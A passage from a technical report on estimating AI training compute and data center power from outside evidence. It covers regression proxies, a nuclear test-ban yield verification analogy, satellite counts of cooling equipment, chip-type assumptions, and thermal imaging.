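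The flattened line is still the right one to use for a new case from the same population with equally poor readings. It is wrong when the quality of the readings changes, for instance when an analyst calibrates on rough counts from old images and then applies the line to a site with accurate counts. Having different people read the same site shows how large the error is, which is enough to correct the slope.

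Errors in the reference runs' compute figures distort the slope less, as long as they are unrelated to the proxy, but they add scatter and widen the interval. An error shared by all the references, such as a common counting rule that leaves out recomputation, shifts the whole line and doesn't show up in the scatter.

### Adding estimates together

The center of a prediction interval, converted back from logarithms, is a median, so the true value is equally likely to lie above or below it. But the interval extends further above the median than below it. With an uncertainty of a factor of 2, an estimate of 150 could be 75 too high or 150 too low. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report for the US Congress, plots a curve with this asymmetry for estimates of a 150-kiloton nuclear explosion.

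The long upper side matters when someone adds estimates up, for example to find a country's total training compute. It makes the average higher than the median, and the expected total is the sum of the averages. If the errors in log C follow a normal distribution with scatter s, the average is 10^(1.15 s^2) times the median, which is 1.06 times for a scatter of 0.15, 1.27 for 0.3 and 1.94 for 0.5. Ten runs with median estimates of 10^25 FLOP and a scatter of 0.5 have an expected total of 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP, although the medians add up to only 10^26.

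Adding the upper ends of the ten intervals overcorrects badly, because ten independent errors will hardly ever all be extreme in the same direction. It is better to simulate the total by drawing one value for each run from its own distribution, adding the values, and repeating this several thousand times. Errors that the runs share, such as a wrong slope, need a single draw per round, applied to all ten runs. Otherwise they will average out, and the total will look far more certain than it is. For a single run, the median is still the natural figure to report.

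### Testing the fit on runs left out of it

A line usually fits the runs used to fit it better than it fits new ones. The simplest check is to leave out one reference run, fit the line to the others, estimate the missing run, and repeat for each run. For a straight line fitted to eight points, the average weight of a point in its own fitted value is a quarter, so errors for left-out runs are typically about a third larger than the residuals. In the invented example, a run one power of ten from the center would have an error 2.7 times its residual, because little other data would constrain the line at that end.

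Leaving out one run at a time is too lenient a test when several runs come from the same developer, because that developer's remaining runs share the same chips, software and accounting. Leaving out all of a developer's runs at once is closer to the real task of estimating compute for a company that has disclosed nothing. The analyst also has to choose the proxy before looking at the results, because anyone who tries ten proxies on eight runs and keeps the best will probably find one that fits well by chance.

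Holding back later cases to test the fit is stricter still. In *Yield estimation using regional mb(Pn)*, Vergino and Mensing (1990) fitted the strength of the seismic signal to the explosive yield of underground nuclear tests carried out in Nevada before 1985, then used the result to estimate the yields of later tests there. Because all the tests were in Nevada, the exercise could not show how the relation would perform on another continent, a question that had already troubled American and Soviet negotiators for years.

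### A line fitted in Nevada and applied in Kazakhstan

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, the energy of about 150,000 tons of TNT. Each side had to estimate the other's yields from a distance. The main proxy was seismic magnitude, a logarithmic measure of the size of the ground waves that reach distant stations. So magnitude takes the place of log x, and the yield, Y, that of compute.

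Small calibration sets had already caused trouble in seismic yield estimation. According to *Seismic Source Size and Yield for Nuclear Explosions*, a later review, seismologists based the first relation between magnitude and yield on some chemical explosions and a single nuclear test, Rainier. The next series of tests suggested the relation was wrong, and disagreement over its replacement helped end the early talks on a complete test ban.

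By the 1980s the calibration set was much larger, but most of it came from the Nevada Test Site. Evernden and Marsh (1987) explain in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* that the United States had declassified enough yields to fit a good line for that site. The Soviet Union had published almost none, so analysts applied the Nevada line to Soviet tests, which took place in different geology.

Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give the published formulas for the two sites, with Y in kilotons:

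Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y

Semipalatinsk (Kazakhstan): magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

For a test of magnitude 6.1, the Nevada formula gives a yield of about 490 kilotons and the Semipalatinsk formula gives about 160. A Soviet test exactly at the 150-kiloton limit would have a magnitude of about 6.08, for which the Nevada formula would give roughly 470 kilotons.

The difference comes from the rock far below the test sites. Western North America is geologically young, and the hot, possibly part-molten rock under Nevada absorbs much of the energy of waves travelling down through it. The rock under the Kazakh site is old, cold and solid, and transmits the waves with little loss. An explosion there produces a distant signal 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units stronger than an equal explosion in the same type of rock in Nevada, according to the Office of Technology Assessment.

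More tests in Nevada could not have revealed this. Yields estimated there from this magnitude were within a factor of 1.45 of the true yield in 95 cases out of 100. For the magnitude 6.1 test, that factor gives an interval of about 340 to 710 kilotons, all of it far above the true yield. The interval was valid for Nevada but not for Kazakhstan, because a prediction interval covers only the differences that already exist among the reference cases.

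US officials subtracted a correction from Soviet magnitudes before applying the Nevada line, and government panels of seismologists repeatedly advised them to make the correction larger. Subtracting 0.35 from a magnitude of 6.1 lowers the Nevada estimate from 490 to about 180 kilotons, and each further 0.1 lowers it by another quarter.

In 1987 the Reagan administration reported that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty's 150-kiloton limit. The Office of Technology Assessment disagreed. Only about 10 of more than 200 Soviet explosions had central estimates above the limit, and so did about as many American tests when measured by the same methods. Because of measurement error, a country that repeatedly tests at exactly 150 kilotons will have about half its tests measured above the limit. Evernden and Marsh blamed the claims of Soviet cheating on a failure to allow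 properly for geology.

### What the on-site measurements found

In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, the two governments let each other's scientists measure one explosion at each site. The American method used a cable in a hole drilled parallel to the one that held the bomb. The expanding shock wave crushed the cable and shortened the electrical circuit. Scientists calculated the yield from how fast the circuit shortened, without using distant seismic waves.

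The Soviet explosion took place on 14 September 1988 at Shagan River, part of the Semipalatinsk site. Hansen et al. (1989) give its magnitude as 6.1. Both governments were still keeping the official yields secret when Sykes (1991) wrote *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, so he relies on a New York Times report that the American team measured 115 kilotons and the Soviet team 122. Both figures fall within the agreed range of 100 to 150 kilotons.

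| Method | Yield of the Soviet explosion of 14 September 1988 |
|---|---|
| On-site measurement, as reported in the press | 115 and 122 kilotons |
| Magnitude 6.1, Nevada formula without correction | about 490 kilotons |
| Magnitude 6.1, Semipalatinsk formula | about 160 kilotons |
| Magnitude 6.1, Sykes's formula for Shagan River | about 112 kilotons |
| Lg waves, Nevada formula without correction | 118 kilotons |

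The uncorrected Nevada formula's estimate was too high by a factor of about 4. The Semipalatinsk formula's estimate was about a third too high, which is an ordinary error for a single test.

The last row of the table comes from Priestley, Walter and colleagues (1990), in *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion*. They recorded the test at four stations within 750 kilometers and used a different proxy, the Lg wave. This wave travels through the Earth's crust and largely avoids the deeper rock that distorts the other signal. With this proxy, the relation fitted in Nevada worked in Kazakhstan without correction.

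In Nevada, though, Lg looked like the worse proxy, with yield estimates accurate only to within a factor of 1.74, against 1.45 for the standard magnitude. Someone choosing between the two by their fit to the reference cases would have picked the standard magnitude, which failed abroad. A physical explanation of why a proxy should behave the same way at a new site can therefore be more useful than a tighter fit. Combining several proxies doesn't replace that explanation, because it reduces only their random errors. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that three independent methods, each accurate to within a factor of 2, would together be accurate to within a factor of 1.5, but an error in the site correction would remain.

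Seismologists still had very little data to calibrate the Soviet site because the on-site yields stayed secret. Ringdal and Marshall (1989), in *Yield determination of Soviet underground nuclear explosions*, relied on one explosion from 1965. They worked out a yield of 111 kilotons from Soviet engineering papers on its crater, then raised its magnitude from 5.87 to 6.00 because a blast that breaks the surface produces a weaker signal. Ringdal (1990) had six small explosions with published yields, too few to fit a slope reliably, so he fixed the slope at 0.75 and fitted only the level.

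Sykes instead calibrated with explosions of known yield from around the world, correcting each for the rock beneath it. He first fitted the line without a set of yields that Soviet scientists had published in 1989, then checked it against them and found close agreement. His results also came within about 15% of Ringdal and Marshall's, which is reassuring because the two methods had different weaknesses.

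Even a single test site was not uniform. Ringdal and Marshall found that, for explosions with the same Lg signal, magnitudes from the southwestern and northeastern parts of Shagan River differed by about 0.15 units. At a slope of 0.75, that difference corresponds to a factor of 1.6 in yield between areas that an outsider might well have treated as one.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The rock under a test site stays the same for decades, so one good on-site measurement in 1988 could correct the estimates for explosions there in the 1970s and for later ones. AI chips and training methods change so fast that a correction measured at a data center in 2024 may no longer hold there in 2026.

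Seismologists also knew the direction of their error before anyone measured it on site, because heat flow, electrical conductivity and the speed of other waves all pointed to hotter rock under Nevada. For a closed AI developer, outsiders have few independent clues about whether its line lies above or below the one fitted to open models, or by how much, and they have no verified frontier run to check against.

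An explosion is also a single event with a single yield, but a data center's total activity may include work on several models and work for customers.

Industrial blasting is probably a closer match to AI training than bomb testing is, because the operator's habits affect the signal. Mining crews usually split a large charge into small ones fired with short delays between them. Khalturin and colleagues found that such blasts typically register 1.5 to 2 magnitude units below a single well-buried charge of the same total size. Forecasts based on the nuclear formula had predicted about a hundred times as many detectable chemical explosions as monitoring networks recorded. Magnitudes varied so much for a given charge size that no straight line fitted well, even within one mining region.

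They instead drew a line along the top of the data, marking the strongest signal that a given charge in hard rock can produce, so a magnitude reading gives the minimum size of the charge. A magnitude of 3.0 requires at least about 6 tons of explosive, but a typical mining blast of that magnitude would have used between 600 and 3,000 tons.

An analyst of AI training who distrusts a fitted line can similarly set a ceiling on a site's compute by dividing its electricity use by the lowest energy per operation that any known system achieves. This ceiling may be several times too high, and a new generation of chips will raise it, but unlike a regression's central estimate, it does not depend on the hidden run being typical.

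## Power capacity read from satellite images of cooling equipment

To estimate the maximum compute at a site, we need to know the site's power capacity, which few operators publish. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the notes to a public database of AI data centers, explains how to estimate it from overhead images. Almost all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat, so a building full of AI chips needs cooling equipment roughly in proportion to its power. At large sites, most of that equipment stands outdoors, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) points out that it is hard to hide there.

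An analyst counts and measures the cooling units, estimates how much IT power they can support, and then calculates how many chips that power could run. Epoch AI estimates that its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. The number of chips is less certain because it depends on the type of chip, which satellite images don't show.

### Finding and recognizing a site

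The search for data centers usually starts with text such as company announcements, news reports, commercial databases and social media posts. Epoch AI, for example, learned of Amazon data centers in Mississippi from a New York Times article. Its researchers then found a large patch of freshly cleared land in images of Madison County, and recognized the buildings there because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. They have also found sites by accident, coming across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in an Ohio business park.

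The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, whose author also worked on Epoch AI's database, warns that data centers can look too generic to pick out without already knowing where they are. This limits the use of satellite images for finding the undeclared training runs that treaty verification has to catch.

Once analysts have a location, they look for three kinds of equipment that warehouses and factories rarely have together. Cooling units are rectangular boxes with fans on top that sometimes look like dark holes. Backup generators, usually diesel, sit in long, fanless boxes lined up beside the building. The substation, which receives power from the grid, usually looks like a gray slab with metal frames and transformers on it. In China and the United Arab Emirates, operators often put the substation inside a building.

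The image resolution needed depends on what the analyst wants to see. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellite, at ten meters per pixel, are enough to show when land was cleared and roofs were built. According to the Federation of American Scientists, recognizing most equipment requires 50 centimeters per pixel or better, and seeing the small fans on some cooling units requires better than 30 centimeters. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer.

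### From fans to megawatts

Two kinds of cooling unit matter most. A cooling tower sheds heat by evaporating water and has a few very large fans. An air-cooled chiller uses a refrigerant, like a big air conditioner, and has many small fans. At the Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle and OpenAI use, each chiller has 24 fans.

Epoch AI collected manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted regressions that estimate a unit's cooling capacity from features visible in an image. For air-cooled chillers, the main feature is the number of fans. Cooling towers have a separate model. Across its models, Epoch AI also uses fan diameter and the unit's floor area. The calibration set is far larger than any set of reference training runs, but it covers only cooling products and contains no data on the power or compute of working data centers.

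Two formulas turn the result into power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from sources other than the computers, such as power supplies and lighting. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centers, estimates that cooling equipment uses 60–80% of a data center's non-IT electricity. If a site uses 0.4 MW of non-IT power for every megawatt of IT power, about 0.08 to 0.16 MW of it goes to things other than cooling. The overhead would then be roughly 1.1, so the correction is usually small.

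Peak PUE is the facility's maximum power divided by its IT power. It is somewhat higher than the annual average because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others unless it has better evidence. Google reported an average PUE of 1.09 for its data centers in 2025, while the Uptime Institute, an industry body, found an average of 1.44 for sites of at least 30 MW. The choice of peak PUE matters most when an analyst estimates IT power from a substation's capacity or a permit, because dividing the same facility power by 1.2 instead of 1.4 gives 17% more IT power.

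Measuring the fans adds a little error. A fan 5.5 meters across covers about 18 pixels in a 30-centimeter image, and misjudging its width by one pixel changes its estimated area by about 11%. If cooling capacity is proportional to fan area, the capacity estimate changes by the same percentage. In a 50-centimeter image, a one-pixel error would change it by about 19%.

### Google's building in Omaha

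Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-meter fans, at one building of Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska. Its model estimates their combined cooling capacity at 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower.

A permit document provides a check. It puts the towers' nominal capacity at 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By industry convention, 3 gallons per minute correspond to one "cooling tower ton", which is 15,000 British thermal units per hour, or 4,396 watts. The permit therefore implies

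144,480 / 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW

The estimate from the image is less than 1% lower than the one from the permit. However, the permit records water flow, and the conversion to heat uses a convention that assumes the water cools by about 5.6°C in the tower. If Google designed its towers for a 7°C drop, the same flow would carry about a quarter more heat.

The match also does not validate an estimate of IT power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the site's page in the database, lists each building at 79 MW of IT power, only three-eighths of the 210.5 MW of cooling capacity. An overhead of 1.1 cannot explain that gap. If the towers serve chillers, they must also shed heat from the chillers' compressors. The cooling tower ton allows a fifth of its total for that heat, which would still leave 168 MW. Google may have installed spare towers, or Epoch AI may have relied on other evidence for the power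 figure, but the page does not explain the difference. Omaha is thus good evidence that fans can reveal the capacity of cooling towers, but it also suggests that installed cooling can far exceed what the computers need.

### How accurate the estimates are

A cooling unit's capacity depends on its operating conditions. The same tower sheds more heat when the air is dry, the incoming water is hot or the fans turn fast, and an ordinary satellite image does not show fan speed. The product specifications suggest that the true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, depending on the conditions the operator designed the system for. Operators often install many identical units and run them the same way, so these errors will not average out across a site.

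Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. It obtained the true cooling capacity in two cases and describes its estimates for both as near-perfect. In other cases, it compared the model's estimates with reference values such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips. The estimates were between 77% and 118% of those values. Some of the reference values are themselves estimates, so this range partly measures how well two methods agree.

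The range also makes the model look more accurate than it would be on new sites. The largest error was originally higher, and Epoch AI then tuned the model using the reference data and theoretical considerations. The reference sites are therefore no longer an independent test of the model. An independent test would need sites whose capacity became known only after the tuning.

Epoch AI's broader estimate, that 80% of IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, is the better guide for a new site. Epoch AI attributes this estimate to "additional analysis" and does not describe the calculation in its methodology. If the errors are lognormally distributed, about 95% of estimates would be within a factor of 1.7, and only about one in fifty would be as close to the truth as the one for Omaha's towers. This comparison is rough because the factor of 1.4 also covers the step from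 cooling to IT power, but tuning or luck probably contributed to such a close match.

Epoch AI calculated a power capacity of about 200 to 500 MW for xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, which has both cooling towers and chillers. The Federation of American Scientists considers this in line with the published figure of 300 MW. The agreement is weak support for the method because such a wide range would also have included 250 or 450 MW.

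A site's power is easier to estimate precisely than most models' training compute. Even the compute estimates that Epoch AI grades highest could be off by a factor of 3 in either direction.

### Misidentified units and missing fans

The largest known error came from misidentifying the equipment. Epoch AI mistook the cooling units at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers, and its tower model gave an estimate of 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The units were actually air-cooled condensers, which release heat to the air without evaporating water. Confusing the two can change the estimate greatly because their capacities are so different. The manufacturer Johnson Controls rates one of its large air-cooled chillers at up to 3.5 MW, about a ninth of the capacity of an Omaha tower.

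The researchers noticed the Fairwater error because the estimate was absurdly high. The opposite error, mistaking cooling towers for chillers, would be harder to catch because it would produce a low estimate, which could be plausible even for a large building, for instance if the operator had not finished filling it.

Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover standard Amazon Web Services buildings, which have no obvious cooling fans outside. One such building can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. An operator who wanted to hide a site's capacity could copy the design. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as operators pack more power into each rack, but a developer willing to spread its chips over more buildings could use it for longer.

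Building size can serve as a proxy when fans aren't visible. A Harvard-led study described in Grist's *Data centers' electricity use is soaring* drew on the footprints of 403 American data centers. However, floor area is a poor guide to power use per rack, which varies widely between ordinary servers and AI chips.

New cooling designs can also make the regressions outdated. According to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate*, liquid-cooled and air-cooled servers at the Galaxy campus in Inner Mongolia share one water loop, and the site needs no conventional central chiller plant. Other equipment still has to remove the heat from the building, but a regression fitted to chillers will not give that equipment's capacity.

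### Permits, substations and generators as cross-checks

Local permits can reveal a site's planned power before the cooling equipment arrives. American data centers normally need an air quality permit for their diesel backup generators, which lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Operators often install enough generators to power the whole site at peak load. Some install much less backup capacity, which is increasingly common at the largest AI sites, and counting generators would then underestimate the site's power. Epoch AI therefore treats permits as good evidence of what an operator plans, but considers images better evidence of what it has built.

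xAI's Colossus site in Memphis shows why an analyst needs both images and documents. The local utility had said that one new substation would supply 150 MW. A third substation appeared to be about the same size, which suggested another 150 MW, and the utility later said that xAI would receive an additional 150 MW, which is consistent with that estimate. Permits were less reliable for the gas turbines that generated power on site. The Federation of American Scientists reports that aerial photographs showed 35 turbines in April 2025, when xAI had permits for only 15, so an analyst who relied on the permits would have missed more than half of the turbines.

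Company statements about construction progress can be too optimistic. Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures of its 100 MW site in Ajman were complete. An image from 3 April shows that builders had not yet finished the foundations, and the steel frame seems to have neared completion only around August.

The best-documented comparison is for Stargate Abilene, where Epoch AI has six sources on power capacity. Some are direct reports, and others are estimates from Epoch AI's cooling and chip models. Their figures for total facility power range from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent. The highest figure is 1.37 times the lowest. If the six were independent and each had the uncertainty that Epoch AI gives for IT power, the highest would typically be about 1.9 times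 the lowest.

The agreement is probably closer because direct reports should be more accurate than a count of fans, and because the six sources are unlikely to be fully independent. For example, the site's developer, Crusoe, published information on both the power capacity and the number of chips in its 2024 impact report, so a direct power figure and a chip-based estimate could both come from that report.

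At a peak PUE of 1.4, each building's 147 MW of facility power leaves 105 MW of IT power, or 840 MW across the eight buildings in Crusoe's plans. This is close to the campus IT capacity of about 820 MW reported by Tom's Hardware.

China publishes fewer documents of this kind, so estimates there rely more on images. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates up to 286 MW of IT power for AI at a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. That figure covers four buildings with dense cooling, three of them in operation. Epoch AI left out the campus's North Zone because its cooling did not look like that of an AI facility. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish press account of the research, gives two cross-checks, 304 MW from the substation and 230 MW from the backup generators.

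Those figures are within about 20% of 286 MW, but they may not measure the same thing. If 304 MW is the substation's full rating, the substation could not supply 286 MW of IT power as well as the cooling, even at a peak PUE of 1.2. It could supply 216 MW of IT power, which would require about 302 MW in total at a peak PUE of 1.4. Epoch AI's database lists 216 MW as the expected IT power of the four buildings once all are running. That is lower than 286 MW because it reflects a reported rack occupancy of about 76% in the Horinger New Area, the district around the campus.

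Images also help to show when a building starts operating. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* cites colored fringes around some cooling fans, which appear when the blades move while the satellite takes the picture, and condensed water vapor above the towers. These signs suggest that the cooling is running, but they do not show how heavily the chips are being used.

### From megawatts to chips

When an operator has disclosed how many chips it has, Epoch AI can skip the cooling and calculate power directly:

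IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × IT overhead

The IT overhead covers computing equipment outside the AI servers, and Epoch AI sets it at 1.14. It trusts this method more than the cooling model, but operators seldom disclose the necessary details. For most sites it has to run the calculation in the other direction:

Number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

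The server overhead covers the processors, memory and networking that share a server with the AI chips. For servers that do not use Nvidia chips, Epoch AI combines the two overheads into one factor of 1.74, which it takes from Nvidia's GB200 system. It then calculates

Performance = number of chips × peak speed per chip

H100-equivalents = performance / (1.979 × 10^15 operations per second)

Peak speed here means speed in 8-bit formats, which for the H100 is twice the 16-bit speed. Epoch AI uses the 8-bit figure because it believes most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers. It also halves any speed a manufacturer quotes for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the numbers, because training does not normally benefit from that shortcut.

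For example, the chips in a GB200 system each draw about 1,200 watts and perform about 5 × 10^15 operations per second at 8-bit precision. One megawatt of IT power supports 1,000,000 / (1,200 × 1.74) ≈ 479 of them, or about 1,210 H100-equivalents. The same megawatt would run only about 690 actual H100s, at 700 watts each with a server overhead of 1.82 and an IT overhead of 1.14.

The result therefore depends heavily on the type of chip, which Epoch AI usually has to infer. It looks up which chips the owner was acquiring at the time and assumes they go into service one quarter after their sale. For a Google site that opened in early 2026, it assumes a mix of sixth- and seventh-generation TPUs, Google's own chips. Some of Epoch AI's data on chip ownership comes from its analysis of data centers, so it excludes that part to avoid circular reasoning.

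The table compares Google Omaha with Horinger and a second site that uses Huawei chips, from Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*. Each figure for a single Omaha building is the increase in the site's total when that building opens.

| Site or building | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger, three buildings | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | 221 MW | 123,000 | 560 |
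| Google Omaha, three buildings | 237 MW | 199,000 | 840 |
| Omaha Building 1 (2024) | 79 MW | 40,000 | 510 |
| Omaha Building 2 (2024) | 79 MW | 48,000 | 610 |
| Omaha Building 3 (2026) | 79 MW | 111,000 | 1,410 |
| Omaha Building 5 (expected 2028) | 79 MW | 401,000 | 5,080 |

Applying Omaha's average to Horinger's 170 MW gives about 143,000 H100-equivalents, nearly 1.8 times Epoch AI's figure. That error is larger than the typical error in the power estimate. The difference is even larger within Omaha, where Building 3 has the same power as Building 1 but 2.8 times the estimated computing capacity, entirely because Epoch AI assumes the two buildings hold different chips. If Google filled Building 3 with older chips, or has since replaced those in Building 1, satellite images of the cooling towers would look the same.

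Getting the date wrong can have a similar effect. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, an index of its research, reports that the record for a single site has doubled every ten months in IT power and every seven months in computing capacity. These rates imply that compute per megawatt at the record sites grows about 40% a year, so misjudging the age of the chips by a year would shift an estimate by about that much. At that pace, compute per megawatt would roughly double in the two years between Omaha's Buildings 3 and 5. The database shows a 3.6-fold increase, so the projection for 2028 looks optimistic, or at least very dependent on one future chip.

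Huawei's chips deliver much less compute per megawatt than Nvidia's. Xataka estimates that the three operating buildings at Horinger hold about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910B chips. It also cites an estimate that Nvidia's latest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as Huawei's, which matches the ratio between the GB200 example and Horinger. Estimated compute per megawatt is 17% higher at VNET Bayin Ulanqab, which Epoch AI believes uses only the 910C, than at Horinger. The few older chips at Horinger probably explain only part of that difference, and the overhead factors may explain the rest.

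The occupancy rate is another assumption that can't be checked from images of the roof. The reported 76% applies to the whole Horinger New Area. If Huawei has filled all its own racks, the true computing capacity would be almost a third higher than 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also counts neighboring buildings with the same owner or operator as one data center whether or not a network connects them, so the total capacity may not work as one machine.

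These uncertainties are small compared with the gap between Horinger and Colossus 2, the largest American site. Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger has roughly 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. Epoch AI elsewhere estimates Colossus 2 at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, so the 7% matches its estimate of about 104,000 for Horinger once the fourth building opens. The three operating buildings alone would have about 5% of Colossus 2's capacity, and all four with full racks would have only about 9%.

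For a sixth building, due in 2028, Epoch AI started from a report that it can hold 100,000 accelerators and assumed that they would be Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT. The building would add about 37,000 H100-equivalents on 135 MW, or roughly 270 per megawatt. That is well below the ratio for the buildings already running, whereas the American trend is for newer chips to raise the ratio.

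## Heat and electricity as measures of use

An image of a data center's roof shows how much heat the site could remove, but the cooling towers would look the same if the hall below were empty. Heat output and electricity use depend on the equipment that is running, so an outsider who could measure either one for several months would not have to guess how full the racks are or how often the chips are idle.

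Satellites can photograph a site's heat without permission, but the images only roughly indicate how much power the site uses. Electricity use is physically tied much more closely to computation, but utilities and site operators hold the meter readings.

### What a thermal camera records

A thermal camera in orbit measures infrared radiation from the ground and roofs. Some of the sharpest commercial images come from SatVu, a British company whose HotSat-1 satellite took images with pixels 3.5 meters across until it failed in December 2023. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, a Space.com article, describes a SatVu image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. SatVu didn't name the mine, but Riot Platforms runs a 700 MW facility in the town.

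According to SatVu, the chillers, transformers and electrical yards have distinct heat signatures that show which parts of the site are active. That would improve on a count of cooling units, because an analyst could exclude the ones that are off. SatVu gave no figure for the power the active parts were using.

Public images are much coarser. The thermal sensor on the Landsat 8 satellite has pixels about 100 meters across, so each covers as much ground as 800 of SatVu's. A poster by Friedland and Holloway for HAQAST, a NASA program that puts satellite data to practical use, shows the QTS Atlanta 1 data center visibly warmer than its surroundings in Landsat images from early 2022. At this resolution, though, one pixel can combine chillers, bare roof and part of a parking lot.

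These sensors measure thermal radiation, and analysts derive temperature from it. *A Mechanism-Coupled Split Window Network* (2025) derives surface temperature from Landsat 8's two thermal bands, but it also needs the amount of water vapor in the air and the emissivity of the surface. Emissivity is how strongly a surface radiates compared with a perfect emitter at the same temperature, and it differs between metal, concrete and grass. If an analyst assumes 0.95 for a roof whose true value is 0.90, the derived temperature will be about 3°C too low.

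### Why surface temperature is not heat output

Most of a data center's heat would not show up even on a perfect temperature map. At ordinary temperatures, a surface radiates about 6 more watts per square meter for each degree Celsius it warms. Suppose a data center uses 100 MW and has 10 hectares of roofs and equipment, all 10°C warmer than they would be with the site switched off. The extra radiation is only about 6 MW, and the other 94 MW leaves mostly as warm air or water vapor.

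Evaporative cooling further weakens the relationship between a site's temperature and its electricity use. Evaporation absorbs heat without raising the temperature, and a site could shed 100 MW of heat by evaporating about 40 liters of water a second. A site with cooling towers can therefore look cooler than one with the same load and air-cooled chillers.

Weather and sunlight also affect thermal images. Wind cools roofs, and clouds block the view. Strong midday sun delivers up to about 1,000 watts per square meter, enough to make the dark roof of an idle building hotter than the white roof of a busy one. Night images avoid the sun, but roofs keep releasing stored heat for hours after sunset.

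Timing is also a problem. Landsat 8 passes over the same place only once every 16 days, in mid-morning, so a 90-day training run would appear in five or six images at most. Each image captures a single moment, not the energy used since the previous one.

An analyst could still calibrate the thermal signal by imaging many sites with known metered loads in different weather and fitting the signal to the loads. A limited search found no published fit of this kind. Friedland and Holloway intend to follow several data centers over time, but they haven't compared the sites' temperatures with their electricity use. Thermal images can currently help show that equipment is running, and at 3.5-meter resolution perhaps which equipment, but they don't yield a calibrated estimate of power.

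### The "data heat island" study

*The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Lio’ and colleagues, 2026), a widely reported preprint, compares surface temperatures at data center sites after they opened with the average over the previous five years. It covers 8,472 data centers outside dense urban areas, drawn from a database of more than 11,000. The monthly temperatures run from 2004 to 2024 and come from NASA's MODIS instruments on a 500-meter grid, with seasonal effects and outliers removed.

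The average increase was 2.07°C, and increases at individual sites ranged from 0.3°C to 9.1°C. The result hardly changed with comparison periods between one and ten years long. The paper also reports an increase of 1°C as far as 4.5 kilometers from the sites, and some effect out to 10 kilometers. Fortune (2026) noted that the work had not yet been peer reviewed.

The Uptime Institute observes that the analysis implicitly attributes the warming to waste heat from cooling systems. The blogger Andy Masley calculates that exhaust heat could explain at most 3% of it. He thinks data centers have hot surfaces simply because they are buildings, so including them raises an area's average temperature, but they don't warm the undeveloped land around them.

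A rough energy budget supports him. Warming a circle with a radius of 4.5 kilometers, or 64 square kilometers, by 1°C increases the heat it radiates by nearly 400 megawatts. Doing this at all 8,472 sites would take about 3.3 terawatts, close to the average output of all the world's power stations. Many of the circles overlap, which lowers the total, but data centers use only a percent or two of the world's electricity.

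Marinoni and colleagues show an abrupt rise in temperature when the sites open, which neither computing nor construction explains well. Builders clear the land and put up the roofs months earlier, and operators usually fill a data center gradually. Imprecise opening dates in the database may partly explain the mismatch. The study has no control group, such as new warehouses of similar size, which would help to separate the effect of computing from the effect of construction.

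Even if waste heat caused the whole increase, the results could not be used to calibrate a proxy for compute, because Marinoni and colleagues compare each site with its own past and do not relate the size of the increase to the site's power.

### From energy to operations

With a meter reading, an analyst can skip surface temperature and multiply the energy by the number of operations that the chips perform per joule:

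FLOP per joule = H × U / W

H and U are the chip's peak speed and utilization, as before, and W is the power in watts that the site uses per chip, including the chip's share of the server, cooling and other overheads. For an H100 with W at 1,300 watts and utilization at 40%,

989 × 10^12 × 0.4 / 1,300 ≈ 3.0 × 10^11 FLOP per joule

A gigawatt-hour is 3.6 × 10^12 joules, enough for about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. At that rate, a run at the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP uses about 9 GWh.

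Llama 3.1 405B provides only a partial test. At 1.3 kW per chip, its chip-hours correspond to 40 GWh, which the ratio converts into about 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP. This estimate uses no metered electricity data, and the 1.3 kW cancels out, so it repeats the 16% overestimate that comes from assuming 40% utilization. Meta's disclosures don't help because Meta estimates its Llama emissions from chip-hours and the chips' rated power, as *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) points out.

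### How much power H100 servers draw

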